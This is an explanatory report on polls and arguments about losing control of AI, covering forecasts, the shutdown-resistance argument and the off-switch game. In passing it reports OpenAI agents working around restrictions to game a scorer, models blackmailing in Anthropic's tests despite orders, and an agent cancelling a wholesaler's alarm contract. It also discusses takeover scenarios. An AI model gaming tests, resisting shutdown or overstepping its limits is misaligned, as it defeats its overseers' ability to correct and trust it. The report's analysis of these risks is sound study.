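The most likely explanation is that people were thinking of their own phones and computers. Someone can be confident that they control their own phone use and also think that nobody at OpenAI knows what its agents are doing. Fox News also notes that the answer was the same nearly thirty years ago, before smartphones, social media or chatbots. Since the answer didn't change after those arrived, it probably reflects how people like to think of themselves, and would not change much if AI became more dangerous.

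The poll took place a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so it doesn't measure how people felt afterwards. But timing alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because Quinnipiac and Fox News asked about very different things.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found a similar split between using AI and trusting it. About 68% of Americans used AI for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024, but they were more willing to let it help with some important decisions, in areas such as jobs, money, education and health, than to let it decide alone. Handing such decisions to AI is the gradual loss of control that Chin and colleagues describe, and people can resist some of it themselves by refusing to do so.

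### Where loss of control ranks among other worries

When people are given a list of possible harms, far fewer say they are concerned about human extinction than about more ordinary harms. In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans about the effects of technology in general. It found that 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

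Extinction is the most extreme outcome of losing control, but many more people are concerned about control itself. In an AP-NORC poll, roughly 8 in 10 respondents said keeping AI under human control should be a government priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A little under half said so of competing with China.

Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life but not about loss of control. It asked about some areas in February and March and others in June and July, and it warns against ranking them all together. Still, the larger differences between areas are probably real.

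| Area | Expect AI to have a negative impact over ten years | When asked |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | June–July |
| Children's safety online | 61% | June–July |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | June–July |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | June–July |
| Mental health and well-being | 48% | February–March |
| Household utility costs | 38% | February–March |
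| Medical research and discoveries | 16% | February–March |

Concern about electricity bills may have risen since Annenberg's winter survey, in which a quarter of people were unsure about utility costs. By the summer, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas had risen from 49% to 61%, though some opponents may object more to the noise or water use than to the bills.

Polls that ask about jobs in different ways find widespread worry. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* that 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation, while 21% thought it helped. Even more voters, 63%, thought AI hurt privacy, while 13% thought it helped.

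All these shares are smaller when people describe AI in their own words. In the Fox News poll, 14% called AI innovative or helpful, 14% called it a bad idea and 12% were cautious. Only 5% mentioned jobs, 3% abuse of AI, 2% privacy and 1% data centres. Misinformation was not a published category. Perhaps only the 1% who mentioned science fiction were thinking of loss of control. If everyone in the 10% who called AI frightening or dangerous was too, the figure would be about 11%.

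Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, expressed both fears when Ortutay and Sanders interviewed him. His "No. 1 concern" was that self-driving trucks would take his job, but he also brought up *The Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control AI.

Voters give AI even less weight when they compare it with other political issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Only 2% did both, so about thirteen in fourteen of those who expected extinction thought two other issues mattered more.

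"Don't care" is too strong, because voters who can name only two issues may leave out something that frightens them if they have a more urgent problem, such as paying the rent. But the result suggests that many people who call extinction "likely" in a survey do not believe it firmly enough to act on it, since someone who truly expected AI to kill their children would surely name it as one of their two issues.

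In older polls, people mostly ranked AI low among threats to humanity. YouGov (2023) found that only 5% of Britons picked robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction in 2016, though the share jumped by ten points in 2023. When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. In a related YouGov survey that year, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe people out, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 67% for world war. In August 2025, Americans could pick up to three causes, and nuclear war was still the most common choice, at 55% (YouGov, 2025). *Pew survey* (Knight, 2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI also rose, from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, though nearly all of that rise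 came between 2022 and 2023.

### Democrats and Republicans

Majorities of both parties' voters see some danger, but Democrats are more likely to call it severe. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The gap was wider in the Economist/YouGov poll, where the share calling the risks of AI "very serious" was 24 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. The comparison is rough because the polls used different questions, and one grouped people by past vote while the other grouped them by party.

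AP-NORC also found that about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In late May, YouGov (2026) had found a smaller gap, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast.

The political difference in worry about extinction is new. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were worried in September 2026, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. Conservatives' level of worry has hardly changed, so it would be misleading to attribute the difference to conservatives losing interest because Trump called the danger a hoax.

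Support for government action is more bipartisan. Most Democrats and most Republicans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was important. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### Age, sex and use of AI

Young adults are often the most pessimistic age group about AI. Annenberg found that 47% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. The shares expecting a negative effect on jobs were 69% and 50%, and on household utility costs 53% and 25%. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern among young adults was still rising in June.

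Other polls suggest the opposite. In May, CBS News (2026) found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The same month, YouGov found that adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to think the pace of AI was about right (28% to 18%). Fox News found that voters over 65 were the only group whose feelings about AI had not softened since 2023.

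The polls may disagree partly because they divide age groups differently. In Annenberg's survey, 21% of people aged 30 to 49 expected AI to be good for the country, almost twice the share among people under 30. An "under 45" group includes people from both ranges, so it will appear more optimistic than its youngest members are.

Differences between men and women are small. Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 worries to do with AI and found that being a woman predicted slightly more concern. In a Fox News poll, women were slightly more likely than men to say that they controlled technology. Political alignment had no significant effect on the overall level of concern in the Clearer Thinking survey, unlike in the September polls. Together, all the personal characteristics that survey examined, including age, sex and politics, explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

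Frequent AI users worry less than non-users about some harms and more about others. In Annenberg's survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But YouGov found in 2023 that 63% of frequent users were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it.

These findings are three years apart, and early users in 2023 may have been unusually interested in the subject. But the findings are compatible, since a programmer who watches an agent do a day's work in ten minutes has good reason both to think it useful and to wonder what it could do if it went wrong. Heavy users were about as likely as non-users to expect harm to privacy (69% against 68%). In YouGov's March 2026 survey, people who had worked in the technology industry were only slightly more likely than the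 public as a whole to be concerned about extinction (43% against 41%).

### Other countries

Optimism about AI is highest in East and Southeast Asia. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025 and found that half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, the highest shares of any country surveyed, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

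Ipsos's online samples in China, Indonesia and Thailand overrepresent educated city-dwellers, so enthusiasm could be lower in the countryside. Both surveys predate the summer of 2026, and neither measures fear of losing control. Someone who likes the AI that translates their messages may still think that a more powerful system could escape its makers. But the surveys do show that Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI in general, so it is risky to generalise from American polls.

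Britain seems closer to the United States. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern there in September 2026. The British research institute NatCen (2025) found that people with right-wing views tended to be more positive about AI's benefits across a range of uses, much as Republicans in the United States are less alarmed than Democrats.

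## Do people think autonomous AI is inevitable, and how do they expect it to treat us?

Most Americans think AI will probably become too advanced for people to control, but only a minority seem close to certain of it. In an October poll of 1,770 adults (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025), 63% thought it likely that AI would eventually become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it, including 25% who thought it very likely. Anyone who considers this inevitable is presumably in that 25%.

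Many people also expect AI to bring both great benefits and great harm. In the same poll, 60% thought AI was likely to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity, so at least 13% thought both were likely.

Some of these opinions can't be very firm. Almost as many people (61%) thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24% expected AI both to stay below the human level and to become too intellectually advanced to control. The results show no "not sure" answer for these predictions, so people who had never thought about them probably picked a side.

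### When people expect it

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, has surveyed Americans about AI since 2021. In 2023 the median respondent expected sentient AI within five years, and one in five adults thought it already existed. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in these surveys the public also expects superintelligence within two to five years.

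Many of these dates are probably guesses. In late 2024, only 35% of respondents in the same series said sentient AI was possible, and 40% were not sure. The question about dates begins "If you had to guess, how many years from now", which takes for granted that sentient AI will arrive.

The Future of Life Institute found in autumn 2025 that 49% of Americans expected "expert-level" AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. In a survey by Public First, 55% expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, and 44% said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence.

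When the question is about something measurable, the public expects slower progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). They were asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. By December 2026, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so even the experts' date looks too late. Perhaps the word "superhuman" makes people think of chatbots that already seem cleverer than they are, whereas a day's programming strikes them as substantial work.

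The experts were more cautious about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as an affordable system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in their jobs. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that agreement came, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

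Experts have changed their forecasts before. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports an older survey in which researchers gave even odds that, by 2047, machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022, researchers had given a date 13 years later. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critique of long-range predictions about AI, points out that people who consider AGI meaningless are less likely to answer surveys about it.

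In November 2026, some prominent people in the field gave much earlier dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind, largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

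According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

| Who | When asked | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public (Sentience Institute) | 2023 | Sentient AI | Median of five years |
| American public (Future of Life Institute) | Autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI | 49% expect it within five years |
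| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI, for non-physical work | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |

About half of the public therefore held a view close to Patel's a year before Patel did, and predicted much earlier dates than the typical expert. That doesn't show they had better reasons. The experts also answered before the summer's incidents and the autumn's mathematical results, so some of them may now predict earlier dates.

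### The argument that it has to come

A date is a forecast, and a person can expect something by 2030 without thinking it unavoidable. The claim that autonomous AI is inevitable usually rests on three premises:

1. AI's capabilities will keep rising.
2. Buyers will reward systems that need less supervision.
3. No company or country will stop while its rivals continue.

If all three hold, somebody will build AI that can act without its makers, whatever most people want.

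Good recent evidence shows that AI is becoming more capable. In April 2026, the best AI could complete software tasks that take an expert 1.5 hours, with 80% success. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

But this trend comes from years in which companies kept spending more on computers and staff, so it can't show what would happen if they spent less. *Making AI Inevitable* finds that some well-known forecasters are unclear about this. Sam Altman has called exponential progress "unstoppable". In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, describes technology as developing by a logic of its own, but he also attributes its progress to customer demand, production costs and the incentives of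 chief executives, all of which depend on people's decisions.

The premise about buyers is partly true. Customers benefit from an agent that doesn't keep asking for permission, as long as its mistakes cost them less than the time it saves is worth. The food wholesaler who lost a cold store full of stock would probably pay extra next time for an agent that asks before cancelling an alarm. One AI professional told Anthis and colleagues that a company would struggle to make money from a model its customers didn't trust. As agents become more reliable, though, buyers will have less reason to check their work, so the premise should hold more often for routine jobs. It is weaker for decisions about money, health or the law, which many people want to make themselves.

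The premise about rivals is the most important and the least certain. The strongest evidence for it is political, since Trump opposes slowing down because he fears China will gain an advantage. The evidence against it is that the heads of three competing companies endorsed a slower pace, and Anthropic then took the small step of delaying a model's training without waiting for its rivals.

Whether rivals will stop also depends on what each believes about the others. Suppose two companies would both rather stop together than race, but neither wants to be the only one to stop. They can both stop safely if each expects the other to stop, but if each expects the other to race, both will race, and the belief that a race is inevitable will have helped cause it. Outside inspectors could help by giving each company a reason to trust the other.

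The race is harder to prevent if each company would prefer to keep racing even after its rival stopped, because it could then take the whole market. Reassurance would not help in that case, and only an outside authority with the power to punish any company that kept racing could prevent the race. The company heads' statements suggest that they would stop if their rivals did, but it is hard to know what a company would do with a clear lead until it has one.

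Governments have restrained other technologies, with mixed success. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, then secretly built a huge programme to make them. AI has far more commercial value than cloning or biological weapons. But the most advanced models need vast numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory.

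### Is "inevitable" a choice described as a fact?

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how stories about AI affect policy, criticises hospitals, police forces and banks for adopting AI as if this were inevitable "rather than a political choice". It finds the same fatalism in people who fear extinction and want central control of AI, enthusiasts who reject regulation, and critics of the industry who think reform is futile. If everyone assumes the technology's course is fixed, they will argue only about how to live with it.

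*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) shows this happening in US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. William Dally of Nvidia told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts had called for a pause, but he said, "I don't think it's going to happen." According to the study, this assumption makes a legislator's job easier in many ways, presumably because a senator who thinks a pause is impossible doesn't have to decide whether it would be right.

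People who believe autonomous AI is inevitable can still try to guard against it. Blumenthal later proposed a bill with Josh Hawley that deals explicitly with loss of control.

The objection also doesn't specify who would make the choice. Humanity could choose not to build superintelligence, but no individual can make that choice alone. In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, 61.8% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some gave their age as a reason ("Who is going to listen to an 80 year old?"), others said that companies would go ahead regardless, and one wrote that AI was "out of the bottle now", much as Dally did. These people have almost no control over AI's progress, but a senator or the head of Nvidia has more influence and therefore much less excuse for talking as if they had none.

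Americans do not seem to be complete fatalists either. In 2023 the Sentience Institute found that 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. At least some of them must have thought a law could make a difference, since a ban is pointless if such AI will arrive anyway.

The three premises make more powerful AI likely if nobody coordinates, but not inevitable. The third premise is a prediction about what certain people will decide, and some of them have begun to say they might decide otherwise.

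### What AI would need to live without people

None of these forecasts is about AI that could survive without humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work altogether, and a system could match the best expert in every academic field without being able to change a fuse. To be self-sufficient in the strict sense, AI would need at least the following:

- Electricity, which means fuel for power stations or new solar panels, and someone to replace cables and transformers after storms.
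- New chips, since the old ones wear out. The most advanced chips depend on extremely pure materials and on printing machines that a single Dutch company, ASML, builds from parts made by hundreds of suppliers.
- Repairs to the data centres themselves, including leaking pipes, broken fans and damaged roofs.
- Robots that can do all this work, along with mines and factories to produce more robots, run by robots.

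The last item is the hardest because the robots must be able to build their own replacements, which the Robots in *R.U.R.* could not do. A system that automated 99% of this work could still fail if nobody made one kind of valve it needed.

AI would not, however, need the parts of the economy that serve only people, such as farms, hospitals and schools. It could run on stockpiled chips for some time, or make older designs that are easier to manufacture. So self-sufficiency may be easier than a list of everything industry does today would suggest.

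Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee are unusual in separately forecasting when AI will be self-sufficient, meaning able to keep its machines running after humans have gone. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median forecast is fifty years. Erdil's 2040 forecast for full automation is the closest of the others in subject, but it is about automating work that humans want done, which is different from self-sufficiency. None of the opinion polls described here asked about self-sufficiency.

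If Patel and Lee are both right, AI will outperform every human expert more than forty years before it can do physical jobs such as mending a roof. An AI that took control during that time would have a practical reason to keep people alive and working, but no reason to let them decide anything. Samuel Butler expected a similar arrangement in 1863.

### What the British expected from AI

Before ChatGPT was released, Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom, asking in unusual detail about AI's effects on people. Those who had heard of AI saw eight statements based on the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction. They rated each statement from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), then rated how likely it was to come true. The researchers counted only scores of 1 to 3 and 8 to 10, so the results leave out people with middling views.

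| What AI might do | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Let people live forever | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Strengthen military power | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Be the perfect friend | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Make people over-reliant and replace them | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Make people prefer AI to human company | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
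| Turn people more into machines than humans | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Respondents thought the most likely outcome was that AI would be useful. More of them were concerned than excited about having AI as a friend, even one "ready to meet our every desire", and about stronger armed forces, although the researchers had classed both as hopes.

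Cave and colleagues call the last statement "uprising", but it does not mention a revolt. Someone who rated it likely might have been imagining a war with robots, a wise machine government or a computer that was very good at chess. About 54% gave it a middling score or no score. In each age group, between 20% and 23% thought it would affect them personally in their lifetime. The survey shows that people disliked the idea of computers becoming more powerful than humans, but it provides little evidence of what they thought computers would do with that power.

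### Hostile, indifferent, obedient or kind

People in the public debate describe four broad ways powerful AI would behave. In one, it hates people and attacks them, as in most films about AI. Few researchers expect this, but some of the Americans who told CBS News they worried about AI acting on its own may have imagined an AI that hates people.

One AI professional whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed in 2021 gave a more thoughtful reason to expect conflict. He complained that people want AI to be a slave, and asked sarcastically how well slavery had worked in the past. He described the plan as "Let's invent something that's more powerful than we are" and then "enslave it". This resembles the plot of *R.U.R.* and Norbert Wiener's remark about clever Greek slaves. The comparison with slavery holds only if AI has interests that servitude would frustrate, which nobody has established.

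Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AI to be indifferent to us, like Bostrom's paperclip machine. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June 2026, about 22% of Americans agreed with Yudkowsky that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. In an earlier Yahoo/YouGov poll, 20% said AI was very likely to destroy humanity. Perhaps a fifth of Americans therefore hold the strong version of the fear, although neither poll question asked whether AI would be indifferent to us.

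People who see AI as obedient think of it as a powerful tool. Another interviewee admired the way Captain Kirk in *Star Trek* taps his collar and tells the computer what he wants, and contrasted this with the film *WALL-E*, whose humans have become "slaves to technology". A third interviewee thought that calling AI a coworker was mostly marketing and said, "to me, it's still a tool." In the YouGov poll, 54% agreed with Altman that AI would change jobs in the same way that new technologies always have.

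The idea of a kind AI has some serious supporters. Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2025 that engineers try to give AI something like maternal instincts, because a mother controlled by her baby is the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. One interviewee hoped AI could pull humanity out of its "current downward spiral", and another thought people probably needed something external to tell them what to do. In that case, people would be giving up control by choice. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", kind robots take control of people's lives to protect them from harm.

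These interviews with 44 people, many of them fairly senior, show how some professionals think but not how common each view is. The interviewees disagreed about whether an AI system is a being that could be kind or cruel. One called a chatbot "an early proto-entity". A researcher at a leading AI laboratory thought such systems had no subjectivity, so nobody could take their perspective, and described them as a "cacophony" of ten million personalities with no overall goal.

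Specialists in AI consciousness are less dismissive. Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems were possible in principle, a 20% chance that they would exist by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. A system that could suffer might have reasons to object to how people treat it, but the best-known argument for expecting AI to resist people does not depend on consciousness.

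### Why a machine might resist being switched off

Steve Omohundro set out this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it under the name "instrumental convergence", meaning that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, summarises it by saying that a robot "can't fetch the coffee" if it's dead. Step by step, it runs as follows:

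1. An AI system has a goal, in the sense that it reliably steers towards some result.
2. It can predict the effects of its actions, and of other people's actions on it.
3. It predicts that if someone switches it off, the result will be less likely.
4. It therefore ranks plans that keep it running above similar plans that do not.
5. Nothing else in its goals outweighs this, such as a strong preference for letting people switch it off.

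A system that meets these conditions will resist being switched off if it can do so with little effort. It doesn't have to fear death to do this, and it would let itself be destroyed if that served its goal better.

The argument applies to many goals because switching a machine off removes nearly all its options. Suppose a machine can either be off or bring about one of nine other outcomes. If its preferences among the ten were random, being off would be its favourite only one time in ten, and otherwise it would have a reason to stay on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). But engineers do not pick goals at random, and the proofs apply only to agents that choose perfectly, which no trained system does.

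Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks the fear of autonomous AI confuses intelligence with ambition. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave humans a drive to survive and dominate, and that intelligence does not produce such a drive "any more than horns do". Machines did not evolve in competition for food and mates, so LeCun and Zador expect them to want to dominate only if somebody builds them that way.

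This is a good reply to *The Terminator*, but it doesn't address the coffee robot, whose only goal is to deliver coffee. LeCun answered that case in an exchange with Russell the same year. He said that the robot's reason to stay on disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that engineers can give it other objectives that take priority, such as never harming people. In effect, LeCun accepts the first four steps of the argument and rejects the fifth.

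They therefore disagree mostly about engineering. If people can reliably build in a preference for accepting shutdown, LeCun is right, and the argument describes a mistake that competent engineers will avoid. But engineers train language models and cannot simply write a rule into them. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, models often misbehaved even when directly ordered not to. Language models could also learn self-preservation by imitating human writing, a possibility that LeCun and Zador's evolutionary argument does not cover.

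The behaviour of recent agents partly supports each side. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents showed no general attachment to survival, since some risked crashing their own runs to learn more about the scorer. That fits LeCun's view that intelligence alone doesn't make a machine want to live. But the agents also worked around one restriction after another to get a passing score. If being switched off had stood in the way of that score, they might have tried to get around that too.

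### A machine with a reason to allow it

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, tries to solve the problem by making the machine unsure what people want, so that it can learn from a person who tries to switch it off.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent is about to cancel the alarm contract. It estimates a 95% chance that cancelling will save the firm £10,000 and a 5% chance that it will cost £100,000. The expected gain is £9,500 minus £5,000, or £4,500, if the agent goes ahead, and zero if it switches itself off. But if it first lets the manager decide, and she knows whether the alarm matters, she will stop it in the bad case, which raises the expected gain to £9,500.

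If *U* is the plan's unknown value to the person, the agent expects a value of E[*U*] from acting, 0 from switching itself off, and E[max(*U*, 0)] from letting the person choose. If the person chooses correctly, the third value is at least as large as either of the others, so the agent has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

The result depends on three conditions that may not hold. First, the agent has to care about what the manager really wants. If it cares only about the typed target of cutting costs by a tenth, cancelling the alarm always counts as a success, and her objection is an obstacle. Second, her judgment has to be better than the agent's often enough to make asking her worthwhile, which becomes less likely as AI improves. Third, the agent has to remain unsure what she wants. Once it is certain, it gains nothing by letting her decide, and if she sometimes makes mistakes, it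 calculates that it does better by stopping her from reaching the switch.

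## Does alarming coverage change what people believe and do?

Several experiments have found that people who read or hear about an AI catastrophe think worse of AI or rate the danger higher, at least shortly afterwards. It is much less clear whether the warnings of September 2026 changed public opinion, because most of the recent rise in hostility to AI came earlier. In the US elections that November, candidates who brought up AI talked mainly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

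### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have complained for years that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Two of them said so again on 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

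Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, named fraud, deepfakes, sexual images of children and copyright breaches as dangers that urgently need laws. He accepted that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger meant what they said, but agreed with Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, that even a sincere warning can act as a smokescreen. The linguist Emily Bender had been less generous in May, telling the BBC that the companies were diverting attention from environmental destruction and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

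Readers might stop worrying about fraud once they have read about extinction. Editors and legislators, who have limited space and time, might also neglect fraud to deal with extinction. The best experiment on the subject tests only the effect on readers.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies, run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

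Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. "Significant" means the result remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some striking results by chance.

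| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (significant) | not asked | +0.25 (significant) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (significant) | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

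The headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average answer rose by 0.28 points, equivalent to 28 people in every hundred moving up one point and the rest giving the same answer as before. In the June study, which used a ten-point scale for the same question, the average rise was 0.31 points. That is about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was not statistically significant after correction.

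The studies give little evidence that extinction headlines distract people from AI's immediate harms. Distraction should have lowered ratings of those harms, but the ratings fell only in May, by 0.42 points for impact, and that result narrowly missed significance. The larger June study didn't reproduce it, and a simple average of the two is a drop of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. In February, the extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of immediate harms. Perhaps bad news about AI lowers people's opinion of it in general.

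This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a limited capacity for worry and that extinction takes up all of it. In the June study, every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, including the group that had just read about the end of humanity. But the article's title slightly overstates its mixed results. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that people do not "automatically" lose sight of present problems when they discuss distant ones.

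### What a few headlines cannot show

Participants answered soon after reading, so the studies can't show what months of coverage do. The effect might build up over time, or it might wear off within hours. People might also get so used to warnings that they stop noticing them. By 2024, everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had already seen more than a year of excited news about ChatGPT, so five more headlines may have had little effect on their views.

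The questionnaire also reminded people of the immediate harms by asking about them, so someone who had forgotten about biased software might still give it a high rating. News coverage can influence which subjects people think about without being asked, an effect communication researchers call agenda-setting. If a newspaper replaces a story about fraud with one about extinction, its readers may not think about fraud that day, even if they would be worried about it when a pollster brought it up.

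The participants were also not chosen for any power over AI policy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the result as evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but notes that it doesn't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

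Showing that extinction talk and neglect of present harms occurred together isn't enough to show that one caused the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) asks whether each supposed effect of the talk is real, whether the talk caused it, and whether it pulls effort away from present harms. For example, critics often say that warnings of extinction attract investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed people, which led to both the investment and the warnings. That probably explains most of the boom since 2022, but it doesn't explain the founding of OpenAI years before ChatGPT. Sam Altman has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings were critical in the decision to start the company.

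### Longer reading and live argument

More alarming material seems to have a clearer effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans seven or eight pages taken from a paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail test. After reading them, the participants had a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning that their answers were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. It doesn't measure how large the change was.

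The same participants' answers about loss of control were inconclusive, partly because the questions changed. Before reading, people judged fairly mild statements, such as that AI systems can influence opinions. Afterwards they judged more alarming ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Someone could have become more frightened and still agreed less with the later statements. The finding that people lost confidence in safety testing has a similar weakness, because those questions also changed. The question about society stayed the same, so its result is more trustworthy.

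To study anthropomorphism, their main interest, Hou and colleagues gave another 718 people neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems (the software that suggests what to watch or buy), in either human-like or plainer wording. Depending on the version, people read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Across both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 beliefs measured, including the one about loss of control.

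That makes it less likely that dropping the word "rogue" from newspapers would have much effect. Readers seem to react more to what an article reports than to the verbs it uses. But the articles in the study were explainers in which no AI attacked anyone, and the researchers did not test "rogue". Word choice may matter more in a story where it affects whom readers blame.

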